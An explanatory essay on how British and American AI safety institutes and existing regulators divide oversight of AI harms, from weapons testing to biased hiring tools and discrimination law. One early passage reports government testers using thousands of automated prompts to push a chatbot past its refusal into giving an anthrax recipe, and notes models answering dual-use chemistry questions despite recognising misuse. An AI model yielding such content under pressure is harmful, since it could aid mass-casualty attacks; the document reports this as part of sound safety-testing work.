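# Dividing oversight of AI harms between safety institutes and existing regulators

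## What safety institutes and existing regulators do

The United Kingdom and the United States oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through two kinds of public body. A safety institute is a government body that tests and researches advanced AI models, usually without the power to make rules or punish anyone. A regulator has legal powers over firms and can use them even when a firm objects. The UK opened the first safety institute in November 2023, and the United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar ones, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

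Safety institutes concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on the most serious things such models might do or help people do, such as designing a chemical weapon or escaping human control. Existing regulators still handle discrimination, misuse of personal data, mis-selling and unfair treatment at work. This division grew out of ministers' statements, the institutes' choice of research topics, and laws that mostly predate the technology, and neither Parliament nor Congress ever voted on it as such. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on both the developers of general-purpose models and organisations that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring.

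### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Much of its work is attacking models to see what information it can extract. The Indian Express described four AISI specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but the testers then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. After a test like this, the team tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the vulnerability and reports back.

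Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISSI also writes tests with outside firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* covers one of them, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale AI built the test and tried it on about 30 frontier models. The models often recognised that a question could have harmful uses as well as good ones and answered it anyway.

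Much of the testing happens before a model goes on sale and depends on the developer's consent. Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, told MPs a week later that nine leading developers had agreed to let governments test their next models before release "for the most extreme risks" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said the state should be involved because companies lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that such tests require, and because competition would push them to cut their own testing short.

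Safety institutes can lose access to models when developers withhold consent. In September 2026 AISI wrote that Anthropic had not given any organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By October, a minister said AISI was testing the latest generation again, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Testers don't need permission when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its weights were published in June 2026.

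Safety institutes have limited power, by design, to act on their results. AISI's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It also states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe, and has no responsibility for release decisions. AISI therefore relies on persuasion and advice. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that in November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from an AISI letter warning that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. AISI still had no power to stop a release, and the government's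 October plans contained "no new regulatory power", according to Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### Powers that do not need consent

A regulator can demand documents, order a firm to change what it does, and in many cases fine it. Some regulators also license firms, so a firm may not trade without their permission.

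Existing regulators are either sectoral, with legal powers over one industry, or whole-economy, enforcing one kind of law in all or nearly all industries. Five of them come up often in arguments about AI.

| Body | Kind | What it polices | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | Whole-economy | Use of personal data | Demand information, audit, order a firm to stop using data, fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
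| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Great Britain | Whole-economy | Discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 | Investigate, issue a notice that a firm has broken the law, support people's court cases; it cannot fine |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), UK | Sectoral | Financial services | Grant or withdraw permission to trade, order compensation, fine without an upper limit |
| Ofcom, UK | Sectoral | Broadcasting, telecoms and, since the Online Safety Act 2023, many online services | License broadcasters, demand information, fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
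| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), US | Whole-economy, apart from banks and a few other industries | Unfair or deceptive business conduct, and unfair competition | Compel documents and testimony, sue, bind firms to long-running orders; a first breach of the general ban on deception normally brings no fine |

Regulators' jurisdictions overlap. A British bank that answers customers through a chatbot is accountable to the FCA for how it treats them and to the ICO for how it uses their data. If the chatbot steers disabled customers away from a product, the EHRC may also get involved.

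None of this requires a statute about AI, because most of the law these bodies enforce is technology-neutral, meaning it forbids a result or a type of conduct whatever tool produced it. The Equality Act bans discrimination in hiring whether the employer used a model, a spreadsheet or intuition.

Safety institutes are also easier for a government to alter than regulators are. Legislation establishes regulators and sets out their powers, but AISI has no such statutory basis. One minister announced it, another renamed it, and a prime minister then moved it to a different department, all without an Act of Parliament. In the United States, the commerce secretary reshaped CAISI's predecessor by announcement.

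### Upstream and point of use

The stage of AI development or use that an oversight body examines matters as much as its powers. For example, a developer in California might train a general-purpose language model. A British software company might then build the model into a recruitment tool that reads and ranks job applications, and a retailer might buy the tool and interview the twenty highest-ranked applicants.

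The upstream stages are when the developer designs, trains, tests and releases the model. The point of use is when an organisation applies an AI system to people. Here, that is the ranking of real applicants, and the retailer is the deployer. The software company between the developer and the retailer fits neither role well, because it did not train the model and does not choose the staff.

Suppose the tool marks down applicants with a gap in their employment history, most of whom are women. AISI may have tested the underlying model months earlier to see whether it would help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology. Those tests would not have found the problem, and a broader test might have missed it too, since the fault may have appeared only when the software company told the model what a good candidate looks like. The problem is easier to see once the tool is in use, at least for someone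 with access to the lists. The EHRC could compare who applied with who got an interview, without knowing how the model works. The ICO could ask the retailer how it used the applicants' data and whether a person checked the ranking. In the United States, if the software company had advertised the tool as free of bias without evidence, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

Acting at the point of use is appealing because the law already applies and the harm has a place, a date and victims. The drawback is that the remedy is limited. If the model learned the behaviour from its training data, the retailer can stop using the tool but cannot retrain the model, which remains in use in other firms' products. Someone with influence upstream would have to deal with that, and the safety institute is the public body with the closest contact upstream.

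### How bias left the institute's remit

In 2023 the British government treated both existing harms, such as bias, and the risks of more capable models as matters of safety. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias by an AI system counted as a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford answered. Clifford granted that many such risks were old ones which AI made worse, but argued that they still deserved attention. Models would become more capable by an unknown amount over the next 12 months, Clifford said, which might amplify existing risks "into a difference of kind as well as magnitude". Clifford was speaking about the summit and deferred to a civil servant on wider policy, so the answer alone does not show what the institute was for.

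In the institute's founding paper, the department listed four evaluation priorities: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The department also included techniques for analysing training data for bias among possible research projects. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones, as quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

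Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, changed the name to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better matched the priorities the team had always had. He wrote that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that it focused on security risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

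Two organisations immediately objected, on different grounds. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from AISI's scope. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and said it was unclear whether any plan remained to deal with such harms if AISI would not. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics and was particularly worried about training data. Dudfield argued that if the government stopped examining what goes into models, it would leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms. An existing regulator could fully address Birtwistle's concern by taking responsibility for harms from bias, yet leave Dudfield's concern about training data unaddressed.

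A spokesperson for the department told UKTN, a technology news site, that "bias and freedom of speech have never been priorities for the Institute". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 founding paper, which listed biased outputs under "Evaluation priorities". The spokesperson may have meant the institute's priorities in practice, and the 2023 testing deal partly supports that reading because it covered only the most extreme risks. Kyle's own wording is more careful but confuses two jobs. Parliament, the courts and the EHRC decide what counts as discrimination, and a testing laboratory should stay out of that. Measuring whether a model treats groups differently is a technical task, which the founding paper assigned to the institute.

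Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme supporting new methods against bias, and the department's efforts on AI assurance, which means checking that a system is fit for its purpose, for doing this work instead. Neither is a regulator, and regulators came up only in the spokesperson's reply to UKTN, which mentioned helping them "keep pace" with AI. The British division of labour therefore rests largely on an assumption that bodies such as the EHRC and the ICO would cover what AISI had dropped. In February 2025, ministers did not spell out what those bodies would need in order to do so.

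### The remits at the end of 2026

AISI's research agenda, published by May 2025, covers six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (knowledge that can serve medicine or weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026.

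None of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) six research areas covers bias, but its agenda does overlap with the work of existing regulators. Under societal resilience, *Our Research Agenda* lists overreliance on AI, disruption of the labour market, and instability in markets when many AI agents interact. Under human influence, it includes the emotional bonds people form with chatbots and subtle steering of users for commercial ends. The FCA or consumer law already deals with much of this. AISI's page on its societal resilience team also mentions chatbots that have influenced young people toward self-harm, which is close to Ofcom's work on online safety. Some social harms have met the agenda's criteria for choosing topics, which are that a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make it much worse, and that a government research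 body is best placed to work on it.

CAISSI's remit is narrower on paper. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a contact point for industry that makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps them write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Unlike AISI, it has a duty to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its stated remit does not include discrimination, privacy or consumer protection.

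The American institute's name changes are a weak guide to its work. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" in 2025, he said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but the body's main role stayed about the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The latest name follows President Trump's order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a system that outperforms people at everything, but CAISSI's work is not limited to such systems. AISI has £66 million a year, compared with about $10 million for CAISSI. CAISSI's staff have recently begun reporting informally to the White House.

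The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which created AISI and answered its critics, no longer exists. Burnham divided its functions among other departments on 22 July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. AI regulation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. One secretary of state used to oversee both AISI and the policy on regulating AI, which now sit in separate departments.

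### Where the division might fail

Oversight of the recruitment tool could fail in two ways. Perhaps no public body has power over the software company in the middle, although its choices caused the harm. That would be a coverage gap, a harm that no body has the legal power to prevent or remedy. Or the EHRC might have all the power it needs over the retailer, but no staff who can test the ranking and no access to the model. That would be a capacity gap, a harm within a regulator's powers that it lacks the staff, money, access or methods to detect and prove.

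A regulator might also have the law, staff and evidence it needs, and still take no action against the retailer because it prefers other cases or because a minister has told it not to act. This is an enforcement gap, and more money would not close it. The opposite fault is duplication, in which two bodies ask the same firm the same question about the same system. For example, AISI and the ICO might each ask the Californian developer to show how its model handles personal data.

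The division therefore raises practical questions. Which AI harms does no existing regulator have the power to address? Where a regulator has the power, can it find the harm and prove it? How often do institutes and regulators actually ask firms for the same thing? And when a regulator could act, does it want to, and will the government of the day let it?

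## The case for dividing the work, premise by premise

Ministers have made the case for this division in stages. The older part is that existing regulators should deal with AI where organisations use it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces this idea to 2018, when a House of Lords committee judged existing regulation sufficient, and to the National AI Strategy of 2021, which kept that position. No safety institute existed then. In 2023 the government added reasons for giving severe risks to a single institute. In 2025, when it renamed the institute, it gave most of its reasons for keeping other subjects out of the institute's remit.

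Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Discrimination, deception and unfair dismissal are already unlawful, whatever tool an organisation uses.
2. Existing regulators have the legal powers, the knowledge of context and the accountability to act on these harms.
3. Severe risks from frontier models have no other home in government, and studying them takes rare skills.
4. A wider remit would cost a safety institute its focus, its political neutrality or the voluntary cooperation of developers.

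The conclusion is that safety institutes should stay narrow and existing regulators should deal with the rest.

One parliamentary answer contains most of this argument. In October 2025 a written question asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said that AISI did research into "the most serious emerging risks" and that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. She listed data protection, competition and equality law among the rules that already applied. She did not answer yes or no, and offered nothing like premise 4.

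The conclusion has two parts, and one could hold without the other. Premises 1 and 2 support leaving everyday harms with existing regulators, while premises 3 and 4 support keeping the institute narrow. If premise 2 were false, Parliament could create a new regulator or give the existing ones more money without changing AISI. If premise 4 were false, AISI could safely take on more work, but that alone would not be a reason to give it more.

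### Premise 1: the law already covers these harms

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defended this premise in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the transcript of a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing on 25 February. He said that the law does not distinguish between AI, linear regression (a simple, very old statistical method) and any other technique when it assigns liability. William Malcolm of the ICO had told the same committee three weeks earlier that data protection law was technology-neutral and had "stood the test of time".

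A clear counterexample to the premise would be conduct that is unlawful when a person does it but lawful when a machine does. Narayan conceded something close to one. The Online Safety Act covers services where users see each other's content, search services and pornography sites, so a chatbot that is none of these may fall outside it. Narayan called the gap a theoretical possibility and said ministers had asked Parliament for powers to close it. This suggests that the premise holds well for laws that forbid a result, such as the Equality Act, but less well for laws that apply to a list of services, because a new technology may not be on the list.

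Even if the law had no such holes, another objection would remain, because a ban on a result does not settle which company must answer for it. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) gives the example of an invented accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign model trained on biased employment data. A rejected candidate sues, and the tool proves to be discriminatory. By DSIT's own analysis, equality law can be difficult to apply to anyone except the accountancy firm, which had the least influence over the fault. The Joint Committee on Human Rights goes further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, accusing large developers of passing liability on to weaker companies that are badly placed to prevent harm.

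The committee also points out that people often don't know AI has affected a decision about them. Technology-neutral law gives them the same rights as before, but someone who doesn't know a machine ranked their application has little reason to suspect the ranking. Some rights are also hard to apply to AI. Malcolm told the committee that a model cannot delete the data it learned from, which leaves regulators to work out what filter or block would satisfy a person's right to deletion.

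Premise 1 therefore supports less than ministers claim. It shows that Parliament need not ban discrimination by AI separately, but not whether the existing ban will apply to the company that could have prevented the harm.

### Premise 2: existing regulators are the right bodies to act

The best argument for existing regulators is that context, meaning where and how an organisation uses AI, determines the level of risk (DSIT, 2024). McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a submission to the Australian government from the non-profit Gradient Institute, explain why a general AI rulebook would do worse. Such rulebooks usually sort systems into levels of risk and attach a fixed list of controls to each level. But one system may be very likely to discriminate and unlikely to spread misinformation, and another the reverse, so fixed controls would miss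 some dangers and burden firms needlessly elsewhere. Developers could also escape the rules by redesigning their software to fall outside the legal definition of AI.

Regulators are also accountable in ways a testing laboratory is not, because they act under statutes and a firm they punish can challenge them in court. The regulators mostly agree with ministers about powers. The ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the privacy problems AI raises were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

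Premise 2 would be false if regulators lacked powers over important harms, or could not or would not use the powers they had. Later sections examine the evidence on each of these. The government had not collected that evidence itself when it relied on the premise. In 2024 DSIT promised to work with regulators to review gaps in their powers and remits. Two years later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan, the minister defending the premise, whether anyone had finished the review. He had not seen any single analysis of the gaps on AI. He could name only one field, online safety, where ministers had looked for a gap, found one and acted. The premise covers every regulator, but Narayan could not say whether those outside his department had examined their own powers, and he agreed when Onwurah suggested that his confidence did not extend beyond his department.

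Holmes, a peer who wants AI legislation, objects that having many regulators who each know their own field but not AI amounts in practice to "no competent regulator at all". That may be too harsh on Ofcom, which says it employs around 60 AI and machine learning experts, but the worry about the smaller regulators is reasonable.

In 2024 DSIT raised a deeper objection to its own position. A general-purpose model can go into almost any product, so it does not fit within any one regulator's remit. If a hospital system and a recruitment tool both use the same biased model, the same flaw causes discrimination in both, but each regulator sees only the part within its own remit. The firms using the model may not be able to find the flaw either. The regulators' main advantage is their knowledge of context, which does not help much with a fault that is the same in every context.

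### Medicines or electricity

Members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights also had doubts about premise 2 because they were unsure whether anyone could stop a harmful AI product before the public started using it. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) is the transcript of the committee's hearing with Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC on 4 February. At the hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, said that much of the evidence it had received favoured a regulator for AI alone. She saw "a direct analogy with pharmaceuticals", a large industry that employs many people and can do enormous good or a lot of damage. No developed country would go without a medicines regulator, she said, even though medicines also raise questions of privacy and human rights.

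Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, said that if AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, governments would typically leave it to the sectors where its effects are most acute. If this technology is different, he said, pharmaceuticals might be the closer comparison and AI might need something more specific. Breeze called the debate live and did not take a side, though he added that Ofcom understood its own sectors well and would want any coordinating body to delegate to it. Dr Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, replied that "AI is not one thing" and that the government should first fund existing regulators properly.

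Chakrabarti then asked whether any of the three could refuse approval for a new AI product. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. Malcolm said firms had to consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but the ICO had "no veto as such".

The medicines analogy depends on a product having a fixed composition and a stated use, which let a regulator run or demand trials before sale and keep a failed drug off the market. The recruitment tool fits fairly well because it has one purpose and anyone with access could test it on thousands of invented applications before it was sold. A general-purpose model fits badly. It has no stated use to test against, and DSIT doubted in 2024 that existing techniques could justify calling any such system safe. Chakrabarti's analogy supports a licensing body, but it gives no particular reason to widen the remit of a research institute.

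The electricity analogy assumes that the supply is uniform and harmless, so any danger comes from what people plug in. A biased model breaks this assumption because it carries its bias into each product built on it. Governments also regulate electricity itself, not only its uses. McCalman and colleagues point out that Australia sets standards for generating, distributing and selling power, much as it regulates medicines and nuclear material at source. An accurate version of the analogy would support rules for both suppliers and users.

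Three weeks later Chakrabarti repeated the comparison with medicines to Narayan, who answered that AI was "not medicine" and was much more like the internet. The internet is an awkward precedent for relying on existing law. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the British government proposed a new regulator for online harms in 2019, then decided to give the additional powers to Ofcom. Ofcom already existed, but Britain needed a new Act of Parliament to give it those powers.

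Narayan's fuller position borrows from both analogies. Regulators would enforce the law after release, and AISI would examine models before release and help developers reduce the risks. This would be something like a drug trial before sale, except that nobody could block the release.

### Premise 3: severe risks have no other home

DSIT's 2024 paper says that the government's first problem with frontier AI was that developers were building systems whose abilities nobody fully understood, and that the institute's task was to find out what they could do. McCalman and colleagues give the fullest argument for treating this as a separate kind of work. They distinguish application risk, which comes from using AI for a particular purpose, from development risk, which exists before anyone has applied the system. A model trained with more computing power may gain abilities that its developer did not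 plan, cannot predict and may not detect before release, such as the ability to help make a chemical weapon. No sectoral regulator would be looking for such an ability, because the model has not yet entered any sector.

The premise that AISI's work has no other home describes its access and methods better than its subjects, several of which other public bodies already cover. Kyle's statement to Parliament in February 2025 named the institute's partners, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. Police forces and regulators have long dealt with fraud and child sexual abuse, which Kyle also gave to the institute. The risk of losing control of AI systems and the testing of unreleased models do seem to have no other home.

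AISI's skills are rare. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical staff into government on lower salaries than the private sector pays. But scarcity can also be a reason for a broad remit. If a country has few people who can test a frontier model, it is wasteful to have them test for one class of harm and then ask a dozen regulators to recruit their own testers for the rest. McCalman and colleagues, who want existing regulators to handle application risk, recommend a technical body partly so that each regulator would not have to acquire the expertise separately.

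A more serious problem is that the premise concerns the stage at which a risk arises, while ministers divide the work by subject, with weapons and cyberattacks on one side and bias on the other. The premise is that some dangers come from development, so someone has to oversee that stage. But the biased model in DSIT's example acquires its fault during training, which makes it a development risk by McCalman and colleagues' definition, even though the harm is discrimination. Anyone persuaded that governments should treat risks at their source therefore has a reason to want someone examining that model during development too.

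A defender could reply that only severe harms justify using scarce staff upstream, but that depends on how one measures severity. A chemical attack would kill many people in one event, while a biased model does modest harm to each of a great many people, who may never learn of it. Reasonable governments could still put the attack first, but they would need to say that they were ranking harms instead of relying on the "no other home" argument.

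### Premise 4: a wider remit would cost too much

Ministers have tended to state this premise as a description of AISI rather than argue for it. On the day of his statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah that the new name matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", which would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said its focus had been on security from the start, but its founding paper does not support this. The premise involves three different drawbacks, which need to be tested separately.

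The most ordinary premise is that a safety institute would lose focus if it took on more work. Any organisation does fewer things well if it takes on more, and this clearly applies to a small body of specialists. An example of bias work delaying security testing would be good evidence for the premise, but Kyle's letter gave none. AISI's current agenda includes emotional attachment to chatbots and disruption of the labour market, so its leaders evidently think it can study some social harms without losing focus.

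Political neutrality matters because an institute that published findings on bias and speech would displease one party or another and might not survive a change of government. The US commerce secretary's complaints about censorship in 2025 show that the danger is real. But a security remit is political too. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised AISI's change of name because it took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI. People who distrust the armed forces may distrust a security institute much as others distrust one that studies bias. The neutrality argument would also fail if AISI could measure differences in how a model treats groups without ruling on which are unlawful.

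The most serious potential loss is developers' cooperation, since AISI cannot test a closed model unless the developer lets it in. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this argument late in 2026 when asked whether the law should force developers to allow independent testing. He said Britain might lose access to models made in the United States and China, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He added that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the companies and no regulation.

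His point was about compulsion, however, and does not show that developers would stop cooperating with an institute that merely asked to test for more things. They might have reasons to, since a report that a model can be tricked into giving weapons advice leads to a quiet repair, whereas a report that it disadvantages women could be used in a lawsuit. The premise would be well supported if a developer had cut off access because AISI's questions were too broad. But the known access problem arose when the remit was already narrow. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 nineteen months after AISI dropped bias from its remit. A narrow remit was evidently not enough to secure access, though a wider one might have made matters worse.

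In February 2026 Narayan called AISI's access to unreleased models unparalleled and saw no reason to change the institute's design. By November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed the lack of a legal right of access as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. If Parliament created that right, fear of losing developers' goodwill would be a much weaker reason for keeping AISI's remit narrow. Developers could then refuse access only by keeping their models out of Britain, which is the outcome Reynolds fears.

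### Responsibility and evidence

The argument often combines two separate claims. One is about who should be responsible for a harm, meaning who decides what is acceptable, investigates, orders a remedy and answers for the result. The other is about who should produce technical evidence by running tests and measuring what a system does. Kyle's 2025 statement combined the two in the case of bias, but agreeing on who is responsible does not settle who should run the tests.

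British police run face-matching software on their national database. According to Stephenson's summary for the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a Home Office report of November 2025 found that the algorithm's rate of false matches was higher for Black people and for women, and reached 9.9% for Black women. Even if everyone accepts that the police are responsible for how they use the software and that the EHRC is responsible for enforcing equality law against them, that does not settle who should have tested the algorithm.

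The EHRC could run the test if it had the staff and equipment. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran it for the Home Office, which has an interest in the result because police use of the software is part of its own policy. AISI might have more experience with AI models, but running the test would take time from its other work. Choosing a regulator doesn't settle who has the competence, access and independence to run the test. The EHRC would have the same powers and the same duty to act on the result whoever ran it.

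The laboratory's evidence would also be incomplete. Stephenson pointed out that police in London had used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. No test of an algorithm would reveal that. Finding it takes records of where officers put the cameras, which an enforcer who knows the context is better placed to collect. So evidence about a single harm may have to come from both the laboratory and the enforcer, while one body remains responsible.

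The distinction between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it is already familiar for severe risks. The business committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply technical evidence for their decisions, and a separate regulator would enforce them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee doesn't seem to have thought that measuring a model's ability to design a weapon would put AISI in charge of deciding how much danger the country should tolerate. By the same reasoning, AISI could measure bias without deciding how much is acceptable.

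Someone could accept all of this and still want AISI to leave bias alone, either to stay focused or to keep developers' goodwill. That is a judgement about the downsides of AISI working on bias, and evidence could change it. The principle that regulators should be responsible for discrimination does not show that AISI should leave bias alone.

### Three versions of the view

Under strict separation, the institute studies security, other bodies deal with social harms, and neither side depends on the other. Kyle's letter of February 2025 comes closest. In it, he assigned bias to DSIT's own programmes and did not mention any help from AISI. This version requires all four premises, and premise 2 in an especially strong form, because regulators would have to produce or buy their technical evidence without help from the government's main centre of expertise.

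In another version, the institute keeps its research narrow and advises regulators. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI "complements" the regulatory regimes with a deeper understanding of models before deployment, and that it often speaks to Ofcom. The idea of a technical adviser is older than AISI. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, concluded that Britain did not need a new AI regulator but that every regulator had to adapt. ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reported that the committee backed plans for a statutory body to advise them.

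This version is more plausible than strict separation, but it has two difficulties. First, if AISI does no research on bias, it will have little to tell the EHRC about the subject. Second, advising regulators makes premise 4 harder to defend, because a developer that gives AISI access to an unreleased model for security tests may object if the findings reach a body that can fine the developer. Supporters would have to say what AISI may pass on, and to whom.

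The remaining version treats the division as temporary. DSIT wrote in 2024 that its approach was "right today" but that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI. The UK would do so only if ministers found existing protections inadequate, doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and had identified rules that would reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation. Even then, DSIT expected only the upstream half of the arrangement to change, with new duties falling on the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Existing regulators would go on making rules for AI's uses.

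Ritchie and colleagues propose much the same, with a flexible regulator for the most advanced development. They would also update discrimination law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to change both halves. Its September 2026 report calls for an AI Bill and a single new regulator covering human rights harms, with duties that extend to developers.

DSIT left ministers to judge when its conditions for ending the arrangement were met, so the arrangement may not be temporary. On the same dependence on developers' consent, the business committee concluded that Britain should legislate for access in the next parliamentary session, while Reynolds concluded that legislating could lose Britain the access it has. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Burnham asked the companies to work with AISI and offered them its evaluations, which leaves the institute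 dependent on their agreement, as it was in 2023.

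## How existing law reaches harms caused by AI

Ministers claim that the law already covers everyday AI harms. This is easiest to check by following one harm at a time. In each case, someone has to match what the system did to a legal test, get evidence from the firm, and persuade a court, tribunal or regulator to order a remedy. The legal tests mostly fit AI well. Getting evidence is harder, because the firm usually holds all of it and may not fully understand its own system.

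### Two tests for discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, race or age. Software can do this if someone writes such a rule into it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, accused iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors, of setting its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had found this out by applying twice with the same details except for the date of birth, and getting an interview only with the later date. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants to settle the case.

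Most hiring tools have no rule that treats women differently, but a model trained on a firm's past hires may mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which can disadvantage women even if nobody considered sex when building it. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that the law on it is aimed at practices that disadvantage a group without being directed at that group.

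Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, a woman rejected by the retailer's recruitment tool would have to show that the retailer applied a "provision, criterion or practice" to men and women alike, and that it put women, including her, at a particular disadvantage. The retailer would then lose unless it could show that the practice was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. She would not have to prove that the retailer meant to discriminate.

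She would not have to explain the model either. In *Essop*, Home Office staff had to pass a test before promotion, and ethnic minority and older candidates failed it more often for reasons nobody knew. The Supreme Court held that claimants must show that a practice causes a group's disadvantage, but need not show why. A claimant facing a neural network that nobody can interpret is in much the same position. She does have to connect the practice to her own rejection, so the retailer could still win by showing that it turned her down for an unrelated reason, such as an incomplete form.

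The American equivalent is disparate impact, which comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* sets out its three stages. The applicant must first show that a particular practice has a disparate effect on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that works equally well and has less effect on that group. A British tribunal will usually consider alternatives when it decides whether a practice was proportionate, rather than at a separate stage.

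### A tool that passes 60 men and 40 women

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and the tool passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The pass rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.67.

American enforcement agencies have used a rough threshold for this ratio since 1978. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The tool's ratio of 0.67 is below that threshold, and 48 women would have had to pass for it to reach 0.80. Under the same rules, a low ratio may mean little when the numbers are small, and a ratio above four-fifths may still be unlawful if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

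| Men passed | Women passed | Ratio of pass rates | How often chance would produce a gap at least this wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | Less than 1 time in 100 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | About 2 times in 3 |
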